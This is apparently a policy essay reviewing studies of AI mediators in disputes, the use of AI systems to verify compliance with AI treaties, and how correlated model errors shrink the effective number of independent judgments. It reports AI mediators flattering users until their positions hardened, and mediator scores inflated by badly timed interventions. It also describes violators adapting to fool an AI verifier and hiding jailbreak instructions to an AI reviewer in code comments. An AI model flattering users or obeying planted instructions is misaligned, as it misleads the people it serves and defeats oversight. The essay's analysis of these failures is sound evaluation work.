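The best-known experiment with an AI mediator gave it a much less demanding task than producing agreements that hold. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the statement with the broadest predicted support, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of non-professional human mediators 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

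However, a group statement is not binding. A participant who dislikes it loses nothing, so she has no reservation point to protect and little reason to mislead the system. The system also chose its statements by predicted approval, the kind of proxy that produces hollow advice when heavily optimised.

Some later work has a similar weakness. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) reports that a 2025 study of live consensus-building discussions found ChatGPT 4.0 the most effective model at bringing participants' opinions into line with generated proposals. That measures influence, so a mediator could score well by talking people into a poor proposal.

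### A dispute over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave participants a financial stake in the deals they reached. They recruited 164 people online to play a seller in a text chat with an angry buyer who believed he had received the wrong jersey for his sick nephew. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited from the same website, and some had none. Each seller first divided 100 points among four aims: avoiding a refund, getting the buyer's bad review removed, keeping a bad review of the buyer, and receiving an apology. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra, depending on how well the deal served those aims.

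The buyer's points and the average seller's points show how a good mediator could help both sides.

| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews stay up, no apologies | 42.5 | 35.2 | 77.7 |
| Full refund, both reviews come down, the buyer apologises | 73.0 | 45.4 | 118.4 |

The second deal is better for both because the buyer cares most about the refund, while the seller cares a lot about the review and the apology. The AI mediators suggested trade-offs like this at 38% of the points where they could speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI typically proposed a specific package, while a human might only say that both sides would have to compromise.

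The clearest result was that negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke. It did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke, or at the moments in unmediated disputes when the AI would have stepped in. But another AI model rated the emotions, and its ratings correlated moderately with people's for anger (0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Anger and fear contributed most to the fall, so part of the result depends on fear ratings that barely agreed with people's.

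The evidence on joint gains is weaker. The AI's advantage over human mediators in joint points grew with the scope for trade-offs, an effect Hale and Gratch call marginally significant (p = 0.056). The effect was significant for seller points (p = 0.04) but not for buyer points (p = 0.16).

The seller or buyer walked out of 47.3% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The 95% interval for the gap between AI and human mediators runs from about 30 points fewer walk-outs with the AI to 8 points more. Reliably detecting a true gap of the observed size would take about 340 disputes in each condition, but Hale and Gratch had about 50.

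Two features of the design made the mediator's job much easier than a diplomat's. The mediators could see both sides' preferences, so they did not have to discover them or recognise a lie. Walking out scored zero for everyone, so almost any agreement beat no deal, whereas a state that leaves treaty talks may do quite well on its own. The results also give little evidence of how the AI would compare with expert mediators, because the human mediators were novices whose results were no better than those without a mediator.

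### Preparing one side before the talks

Bergen and Kraus compared an AI mediator with professionals, but only in pre-mediation, when a mediator talks privately with one party before the negotiation. In their first study, 38 students imagined a quarrel with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student prepared for eight to ten minutes, 20 with an AI system built on GPT-4o and 18 with a professional mediator, but the negotiation never took place.

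On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. The AI estimated the students' preferences with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professionals. This is a real skill, since a mediator has to know what each party cares about before proposing a trade. But unlike diplomats, the students had no reason to hide their preferences.

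The transcripts showed that the AI affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, almost twice the professionals' rate of 18.9%, a problem that did not show up in the trust ratings. After the session, students who had prepared with the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 on average), while those who had prepared with professionals rated them as less important (down 0.36). The AI's flattery may therefore have hardened positions that the students would have to soften in the talks. A second AI module checked every message before the student saw it but rejected only 2.6% of them, because each affirming message looked harmless on its own.

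Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and ask whether the student's hopes were realistic. With 22 new students, the share of its messages that were affirming fell to 16.8%. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer significant. This doesn't show that honesty reduces trust, because the sample was too small and students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. But a supplier tuning the system for trust alone would have had little reason to make this change.

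### When to speak, and to whom

A human mediator spends much of a session deciding when to keep quiet. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could identify the turn at which a mediator should step in, using AI-generated conversations between people from different countries in which a clash of values began at a known turn. The models' accuracy ranged from 11.3% to 35.8%, compared with about 16.7% for guessing. Five of the six mostly chose turns that were too early, largely regardless of what the speakers had said. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy in five of the six.

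The models date from 2024, so current systems may do better. Training also fixed much of the problem, as accuracy rose above 91% after Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on similar conversations. But an AI system generated both the training and the test conversations, and nobody knows how far the skill extends to real disputes.

Lee and colleagues measured how far a speaker's attitude towards the other culture improved after the mediator spoke. This measure could reward bad timing. Before training, the two models with the worst timing got higher overall scores than they did afterwards. When a model spoke too early, the simulation continued without the instruction that started the quarrel, so the speakers stayed friendly and the mediator scored well. In one model, badly timed interventions scored 0.99 and correctly timed ones 0.66. A ministry could also overrate mediators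 if it judged them on disputes that would have calmed down anyway, which is one reason to include cases with no mediator.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing mediation with difficult parties in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*. They ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes, with AI systems playing every role. Without special instructions, all parties accepted the final solution in 82% of cases. The rate fell to 29% when one party put its own interests first and tried to dominate, and to 11% when every party did so. A mediator tested only on reasonable parties would look far better than it would in a hard negotiation, although simulated parties may give way more or less easily than human ones.

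Chen and colleagues also found agreements that left the parties with little satisfaction. When all parties put the others' interests ahead of their own, 97% of cases ended in acceptance, but satisfaction was slightly lower than in the ordinary runs (53.4 out of 100, compared with 54.8). They call this "surface-level consensus". The AI judge's satisfaction ratings matched those of human experts only loosely, with an agreement score of 0.36, so such a small difference proves little by itself. Ministries should still worry most about this pattern, because success rates make it look like an improvement.

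### From a refund to a treaty

The table shows how each experiment differs from a negotiation between rivals.

| Experiment | Parties | Could they refuse a deal? | Reason to mislead the mediator | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Members of the public | There was no deal to refuse | Little | After the discussion |
| Hale and Gratch | Human seller, AI buyer | Yes, for a score of zero | Little, as the mediator saw their preferences | End of the dispute |
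| Bergen and Kraus | One student, two fictional roommates | Nobody negotiated | Little | Straight after preparation |
| Lee and colleagues | AI speakers | There was no deal to refuse | None | End of the conversation |
| Chen and colleagues | AI parties | Yes | Some had orders to compete, none to lie | End of the mediation |

None of these experiments tested whether a mediator could keep one side's secrets from the other, or whether participants later kept their agreements. The human participants were volunteers, and most could lose a few dollars at most. Diplomats may attend talks to stall for time, and they answer to governments that can reject what they sign. They will also have months to study a mediator's habits and learn which complaints change its proposals.

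Participants' ratings of the mediator still have some value. Parties that distrust a mediator will tell it nothing useful or refuse to attend, so a very low rating is a good reason to reject the mediator. A high rating is much less informative because it may reflect flattery or a wish to avoid conflict. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about their own scores, which could reflect either a real change of attitude or a polite effort to save face.

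The experiments give better grounds for using AI in disputes where people now get little help. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive preparation with the parties in civil cases and 61% skipped it in family cases. Without an AI system, those parties would get no such preparation, so the threshold for relying on one is low. The threshold is higher for a foreign ministry that has experienced negotiators.

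### A drafting aid for one side is not a mediator

Diplomats and analysts already use AI around negotiations, but the known uses differ from neutral mediation. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, built a tool called Strategic Headwinds to look for terms that might end the war in Ukraine. It draws on past peace treaties and published accounts of each side's demands. Such a tool can find possible trades that a tired team has overlooked, but it relies on public demands, which are usually a poor guide to a negotiator's reservation point.

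The lab also compared how leading models respond to foreign-policy crises, and found that some recommend force much more readily than others. Newer models may rank differently, but changing suppliers could still change the advice a ministry receives on when to threaten or walk out. The ministry should test each candidate model on the same crises before choosing one.

Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy who negotiates with the United States over Ukraine, described a more partisan use of AI on 27 November 2026. According to Gândul, a Romanian newspaper that cited the Russian state agency TASS, he said that AI certainly helps to prepare negotiations. A user can describe a possible agreement, get the system's ideas, and then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's position and address its concerns. Minval Politika (2026), an Azerbaijani news site, reports that he also stressed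 the need to check the results.

Reports differ on whether Dmitriev had done this himself. UNN's *Putin’s representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) states that he was using AI on the Ukraine agreement, but the quoted words describe only what a user could ask. Gândul and Minval Politika say he did not specify whether he had used it. His statement is good evidence that a senior negotiator finds the idea attractive, but weak evidence about what happened in the talks.

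A drafting aid succeeds if its own side does better, but a neutral mediator must leave both sides better off than they would be without a deal, and it must keep each side's secrets. A ministry therefore can't treat a good record in one job as proof of ability in the other. An aid that finds stronger arguments for one position may make agreement harder, as the affirming AI seems to have done with the students.

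The two roles can also blur when one side's draft becomes the common text. According to Gândul, a 28-point American peace plan for Ukraine provoked strong reactions in Europe in late 2025 because it favoured Moscow's demands, and Reuters reported that Russians had written the underlying document. Nothing suggests that AI wrote it. But if an AI system can quickly produce a balanced-looking draft for one side, the other side should ask who instructed the system before treating the draft as neutral.

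### A test a foreign ministry could run

A ministry could test a mediator on past negotiations whose archives reveal what each side would have accepted. Famous cases are unsuitable because the model's training data may include memoirs that reveal the outcome. The ministry should prefer recently opened files, change the names, figures and subject matter, and drop any case that the model can identify. Experienced negotiators would play the parties, each with a secret reservation point, a value for every possible term, and pay that depends on the result. The ministry should run each case with the AI mediator, with a professional mediator and with no mediator, using different players each time.

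The main score would be the share of the available surplus that the parties obtain. Suppose that without a deal one side gets 30 points and the other gets 20, and that the best possible agreement is worth 120 in total. If the mediated deal gives them 55 and 40, they gain 45 of a possible 70 points, or 64%. A deal that leaves either side with less than it would get without one counts as a failure, however large the total.

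The ministry should then run each case again with one party told to deceive the mediator. Suppose the deceiver now gets 68 and the honest side 24. Together they still capture 60% of the surplus, down from 64%, but the honest side's gain drops from 20 points to 4. The ministry should therefore record each side's gain as well as the total, or it may approve a mediator that rewards lying.

To test confidentiality, the ministry can pay each player to guess the other side's reservation point before and after the session. If the guesses improve more than in sessions where the mediator never learned that figure, the mediator is revealing information about it. This method would also detect cases where players infer the figure from the mediator's proposals.

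For the last measure, the players return each month for a year, learn of an event such as an election or a technical breakthrough, and decide whether to keep each term when they would gain by secretly breaking it. The ministry can also offer the mediator real, minor disputes between its own departments, chosen at random from those in which both sides agree to take part, and see which terms are still being kept after twelve months. Someone other than the mediator must check who has kept them.

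If the ministry counted every term that survived, a supplier would be tempted to build a mediator that proposes easy or vague terms. The ministry should count only terms that require a party to give something up, and only if two outside readers agree on what would count as breaking them. It should also report how many disputes ended without a deal, because a mediator would get an excellent record by settling only the easiest disputes.

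Comparing mediators on compliance takes far more cases than comparing them on the surplus score. If the difference between two mediators' surplus scores on the same case typically varies by 30 percentage points, about 32 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 15 points. But if 60% of agreements from professional mediators survive the year and only 45% of the AI's do, the ministry would need about 170 agreements from each to detect the gap reliably. Few ministries could afford that alone, but governments that might later accept the same mediator could share the cost. Each could then write some of the cases and supply some of the deceivers. Ideally, different AI models would advise the two sides so that the parties don't share one model's mistakes.

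## Checking an AI system that verifies compliance

A ministry that tests a mediator has to tell one of the players to lie, but an AI verifier judges parties that gain by deceiving it. A laboratory that wants to train above the ceiling will study the verifier and arrange its records to pass. The detection rate, meaning the share of violations the verifier catches, is therefore likely to be lower in use than in any test that leaves out such deception.

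### Why the detection rate falls in use

Testers can estimate a detection rate from past violations, but the record contains only violations that somebody caught. A polygraph examiner told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake", according to a 2005 article from the Center for Inquiry, an American sceptics' organisation. Examiners usually give the test when other evidence is weak, so little could have exposed his mistakes. A supplier could truthfully make the same claim about an AI verifier that misses most violations.

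Testers can also stage violations, but they have only weeks to think of hiding places. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect the violator to be a well-resourced state. They cite a description of the most capable attackers as operations of about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They add that once AI systems match human experts, such an operation might look more like 100,000 AI workers.

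An AI verifier is exposed to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. A clean report is a proxy for compliance, and once sanctions depend on it, a violator can improve the report without changing its conduct. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects similar pressure on the conditions for relaxing a treaty. Companies with a stake in frontier AI would work to satisfy such a condition whatever its purpose, and other parties might work to keep the limits after they had stopped being useful. Finke also notes that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. An expiry date, for example, is clear but doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. If an AI verifier turned a vague condition, such as "the risk has fallen", into a score, the parties would compete to move the score, so the verifier could seem to remove this trade-off without doing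 so.

Physical checks face the same pressure, but inspectors can sometimes calculate how much a check will withstand, which no one can do for an AI system that reads research notes for signs of cheating. Scher and Thiergart propose wiring AI chips into groups of 128 with very slow connections between groups. Training a large model across groups requires exchanging huge updates, while running a finished model requires sending only short pieces of text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that training needs 131 gigabytes per second in each direction and running the model needs 85 kilobytes per second, a gap of about 1.5 million times. Training methods that send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often would shrink the gap to about 150 times, but their suggested limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still slow such training about a hundredfold.

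A ministry can partly test how well the verifier withstands deliberate evasion by paying a skilled team to defeat it and letting the team learn from each attempt. Suppose the team stages 30 violations in each round, and the verifier catches 27 in the first round but only 12 in the fifth, after the team has studied the verifier's earlier reports. The ministry should plan on a detection rate of 40%, not 90%, and even 40% is optimistic if a rival state would spend more than the team did. The ministry should also count false alarms at sites where the team staged nothing, since a verifier that flagged every site would catch all 30 violations.

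A verifier must catch 74 staged violations in a row before testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 4 in 100. Even then, that confidence covers only the evasion methods they tried.

### What an AI verifier could do under a treaty

The simplest job for an AI verifier is reviewing inspection data. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a trusted AI model could classify large amounts of material, such as video from data centre cameras, and flag possible violations, so that human inspectors could watch a few minutes of footage instead of thousands of hours.

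An AI verifier could also compare records with declarations. In the procedure that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre declares what its chips did, and the inspecting side re-runs a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match and the declared jobs fill nearly all the available chip time, too little time remains for a banned training run. If a state hides a banned run behind 30 false entries and inspectors re-run a random 5% of all entries, they have a 79% chance of catching at least one false entry. If the state needs only three false entries, the chance falls to 14%. Studying the method helps the violator less than usual, because the violator cannot know which entries the inspectors will draw. However, Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that rivals both trust "a tall order".

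The most ambitious job for an AI verifier is to judge confidential evidence without revealing it, as Forethought's AI auditor would. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research. In one of them, an AI system would read all the code at high-risk companies, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings that bear on compliance, such as that a program contains a new training method.

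Scher identifies two weaknesses. Inspectors must confirm that the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewer is competent, is not sabotaging the check and cannot be jailbroken. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its rules. A laboratory could hide instructions to the reviewer in a program's comments.

Missing most violations is sometimes tolerable. Scher and Thiergart discuss a classifier, a small model that labels every request to a large AI system as permitted or forbidden. Serious violations would take many requests, and catching even one of those requests would matter. If the classifier catches only 1% of forbidden requests and the violator needs 1,000 of them, the chance of at least one catch is above 99.99%. That calculation assumes that each request is caught or missed independently, which is false if the violator finds one disguise that fools the classifier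 and uses it for all 1,000 requests.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore hide the classifier's workings and verdicts from the country that runs it. They also want people to check the requests it flags, perhaps through a multinational committee, although it may be hard to agree on a procedure that leaks no secrets. At a billion requests a day, one false alarm per million would give the committee 1,000 innocent requests to read daily.

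### How ready the mechanisms are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible each mechanism was and how long it would take to develop.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI developers' staff | High | Under 1 year |
| Classifiers that read requests to AI systems | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Proof that those classifiers are running | Medium | 1–4 years |
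| AI review of confidential data that reveals only the result | Medium | 1–4 years |
| AI systems trained never to help break a treaty | Medium | 1–100 years, with a question mark |

Scher and Thiergart add that a model capable enough for confidential review may not be trustworthy, and that models need better resistance to jailbreaks before they are used this way. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, but most of the other approaches need years of research. Scher and Thiergart think a government that prioritised these mechanisms could have minimal versions in months and sturdier ones in a few years. They do not expect the mechanisms to withstand superintelligent AI.

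Work from 2026 largely supports this picture. Scher notes that companies already use AI tools to review code for bugs and security flaws, and thinks some of these tools could be adapted to look for treaty violations, but he lists checks on what chips are doing among the mechanisms that need significant research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. It also cites a framework with four levels of AI audit. The framework's creators think the highest level, which is designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a recently emerged field.

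Planners have plenty of ideas but lack a measurement that both sides accept. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare verification for AI with verification under the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty prohibited the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, a reading any trained expert could check. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, since methods for looking inside a neural network do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

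Governments could learn how verification methods fail by using them to enforce existing export controls, before a treaty depends on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, includes one that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers.

### What the polygraph shows

The US government has already relied on an instrument without enough evidence that it works. According to Scher, the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph examinations for all their personnel, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, illustrated the difficulty in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

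| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Set to spare most loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

The Council assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test that catches 8 spies also fails about 1,660 loyal employees, and one that catches 2 fails about 40. Both results are close to the Council's figures.

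The assumed accuracy was generous. The National Research Council plotted the results of 52 laboratory datasets beside curves with accuracy indexes of 0.81 and 0.91. At 0.81, catching 8 spies would mean failing about 3,400 loyal employees. The laboratory examinees also had no training in countermeasures, or tricks to beat the test, whereas a foreign service would presumably train its spies. The council called research on screening itself "too limited to support any judgments". According to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*, the committee's chairman called the polygraph a "blunt instrument" and warned of overconfidence in it.

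A polygraph may also work better on some questions than on others. In a criminal investigation, an examiner asks about a known event. In screening, the examiner can only ask something general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information, and an honest person may not be sure of the answer. An AI verifier faces the same problem when a treaty requires it to determine whether a laboratory does any restricted research. It has a better chance of determining whether a particular cluster ran a particular job in March.

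Scher nevertheless lists polygraphs among the possible checks on AI researchers, because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. That is reasonable if investigators can follow up on everyone the test flags. In the Council's first case, they would have to investigate 1,606 people to find 8 spies.

### A thousand sites and ten violators

The same arithmetic applies to a treaty. In a hypothetical case, an AI verifier checks 1,000 sites, 10 of which are breaking the rules. It catches 90% of violators in tests and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. After the violators adapt, it catches only 40% of them.

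| | Detection at 90% | Detection at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 9 | 4 |
| Compliant sites flagged, on average | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Chance that a flagged site is a violator | 15% | 7% |
| Violators missed | 1 | 6 |
| Chance that an unflagged site is a violator | 0.1% | 0.6% |

At best, 9 of the verifier's roughly 58 flags are correct. After adaptation, 4 of about 54 are correct, and the verifier misses 6 violators. The change is hard to notice from the reports because the number of flags barely moves. If nobody were breaking the treaty, the verifier would still raise 50 flags on average, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 7.

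Deterrence weakens much more than the flag count suggests. A site that weighs only its own gains and losses will cheat if the gain from an undetected breach, times the chance of escaping, exceeds the penalty times the chance of being caught. The gain must be more than nine times the penalty if the chance of detection is 90%, but only more than two-thirds of the penalty if it is 40%. A verifier with an undeserved reputation may still deter cautious parties, just as people who believe in the polygraph may confess to things it would not have detected, but the party that most wants to cheat has the strongest reason to find out how well the verifier works.

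False alarms damage trust even when everyone complies. If two states have 500 sites each, every round of checks wrongly accuses about 25 on each side. The accusing government sees evidence of cheating, while the accused government sees harassment or an excuse to inspect its laboratories. After four rounds, about 18% of compliant sites would have been flagged at least once if the errors were independent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends following up suspicions before any enforcement action. This requires a treaty that grants the necessary access and governments willing to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections at any facility in another member state, but Scher notes that none has yet exercised it.

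Detection also has to come in time for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes development catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. In the example, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the time left to respond falls to 6.89 months and the burden of deterring a breach begins to exceed the value of cooperation.

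Gan's payoffs are assumptions, so the dates are only illustrative, but shorter response times make a weak verifier less likely to catch a breach in time. If checks are quarterly and independent, a verifier with a 40% chance of detecting a breach at each check has an 87% chance of catching it within a year. Within 5.74 months, it gets at most two checks, so its chance is at most 64%.

In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. This is a strong reason to want AI verifiers, provided the cheaper checks still catch violators who adapt. A ministry would gain nothing by halving its costs if it had to accept a much lower detection rate.

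### Laboratories that rate their own work

Some AI companies already use their own models to judge themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the index, Claude models, under human supervision, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic cautioned that its own models had made the ratings.

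Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, gives a good reason for releasing such figures. Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from within the companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic also called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic's index is useful evidence for anyone designing that mechanism, but outsiders could not rely on it to check a company's compliance.

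No treaty penalises a high score today, so Anthropic has less reason to manipulate the index than a company would if a treaty capped automated research. A high score may impress investors but also alarm regulators. The ratings could also be wrong without manipulation. A model may overrate work that resembles its own, and having one model grade another does not help much if both make the same mistakes. If a newer model rated the August work, part of the rise could come from the change of rater.

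Outside reviewers could test the index by rating 200 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing the model's answers. If the true share were 26%, their estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 26% from 1%. The same model should also re-rate the February work. If a treaty came to depend on the index, the reviewers would have to choose the sample themselves and know that the list they drew from was complete. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside high-risk companies, as US regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

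### When an imperfect verifier is worth using

Supporters of AI verification can reply that the system only has to do better than inspectors or satellites alone. Satellites set a low standard, because a cluster of 5,000 AI chips probably uses too little power for them to notice. Scher and Thiergart calculate that such a cluster needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

Inspectors can find many more violators if they visit the sites an AI verifier flags. If they catch 92% of the violations at sites they visit, 54 visits to random sites would find about 0.5 of the 10 violators on average. Visiting the 54 sites flagged by the weakened verifier, which detects only 40% of violators, would find 3.7, about seven times as many. The verifier stops helping once violators reduce its detection rate to 5%, the rate at which it flags compliant sites. Below that, violators are less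 likely to be flagged than compliant sites, and inspectors would do better to choose sites at random.

This reply justifies using a verifier alongside inspectors, but not in place of them. Inspectors also need to keep some visits random, or a site that has learned to avoid flags can cheat without risk. Those visits also test the verifier, but slowly. If it detects 40% of violations, inspectors would need about 170 random visits to unflagged sites to find one violation it missed, so a few visits that find nothing are very weak evidence that the verifier works.

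The other reply, made by Scher and Thiergart, is that several imperfect checks can work together. If three checks each have the weakened verifier's rates and err independently, the results depend on how the ministry combines them.

| Rule for flagging a site | Violators flagged, of 10 | Compliant sites flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 4 | About 50 |
| Any of three checks raises an alarm | 7.8 | About 141 |
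| At least two of three raise an alarm | 3.5 | About 7 |

The first way of combining them nearly doubles detection but almost triples the false alarms. The second catches slightly fewer violators than one check alone, but about one flag in three is real, compared with one in thirteen. A ministry with many inspectors and good access should prefer the first, but the second is safer if each accusation could cause a diplomatic crisis.

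Combining several checks helps only if a violator has to defeat each one separately. Three AI systems that read the same falsified records may count as little more than one check, while a camera, a power meter and an interview with an engineer are much harder to fool with a single trick. Moving the work to an undeclared site defeats all of them. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge, and reports an estimate that developers created about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models using less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects, so a government that cut either to fund an AI verifier would weaken the checks on what the verifier is most likely to miss.

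## Working out how many independent judgments there really are

A planner can overcount advice just as she can overcount checks based on the same records. Suppose ten agencies in different countries recommend a proposed training ceiling, but each wrote its assessment with one of the same three AI models. The planner would be overcounting if she concluded that the advice must be sound because ten separate bodies were unlikely to reach the same wrong answer.

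Suppose an agency working alone picks the better of two policies 70% of the time, and the planner starts out undecided. Each independent agency that recommends the ceiling multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, so ten of them bring the odds to about 4,800 to 1. If all ten repeated a single model's answer, the odds would be only 7 to 3. If the ten answers came from three models with unrelated errors, the odds would be about 13 to 1. They would be lower if the models had correlated errors, meaning that they tended to make the same mistakes on the same cases.

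### Deriving the effective number

The planner needs to know the effective number of independent judgments, which is how many fully independent judgments would be as informative as the correlated ones she has. Suppose *n* advisers estimate the same quantity and she averages their estimates. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and any two advisers' errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

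[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²]/*n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

The average of *m* independent judgments would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never reaches it.

| Error correlation | 3 advisers count as | 10 advisers count as | 20 advisers count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
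| 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.69 | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.56 |
| 0.77 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish published it in 1965. It assumes all advisers are equally accurate and the errors of every pair are equally correlated. It also ignores any bias that stays the same from question to question, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. Ten advisers who each overstate risks by 10 points on average could have uncorrelated errors and a high effective number, but their combined estimate would still be about 10 points too high.

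### How alike the models' errors are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three models from different companies on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus: GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a shared bias that the formula leaves out.

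Spiro concludes that three such models have an effective size of about 1.3. That is the limit for any number of models at this correlation, and the correct figure for three is 1.18. The error matters little in practice, since either way a planner who consults all three learns hardly more than she would from one.

The pattern extends beyond forecasting. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten possible answers, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

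Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Careful agencies that each buy one of the best models may therefore end up with the models whose mistakes are most alike.

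Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. The judge underrated more accurate models, because it could not recognise right answers that it had missed.

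Developers often try to solve this with a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it was split.

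Other panels have done somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges counted as 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product data for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still beat every judge in it. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one dataset and did worse than that member on the others. A panel can be worth using, but the number of judges is a poor guide to how much to trust it.

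### The luck that all forecasters share

Spiro's figure of 0.77 overstates how much the three models misjudged together. With *q* as the true chance of an event and *p* as the forecast, as in the Brier score formula, the error against an outcome *o* of 1 or 0 is

*p* − *o* = (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *o*).

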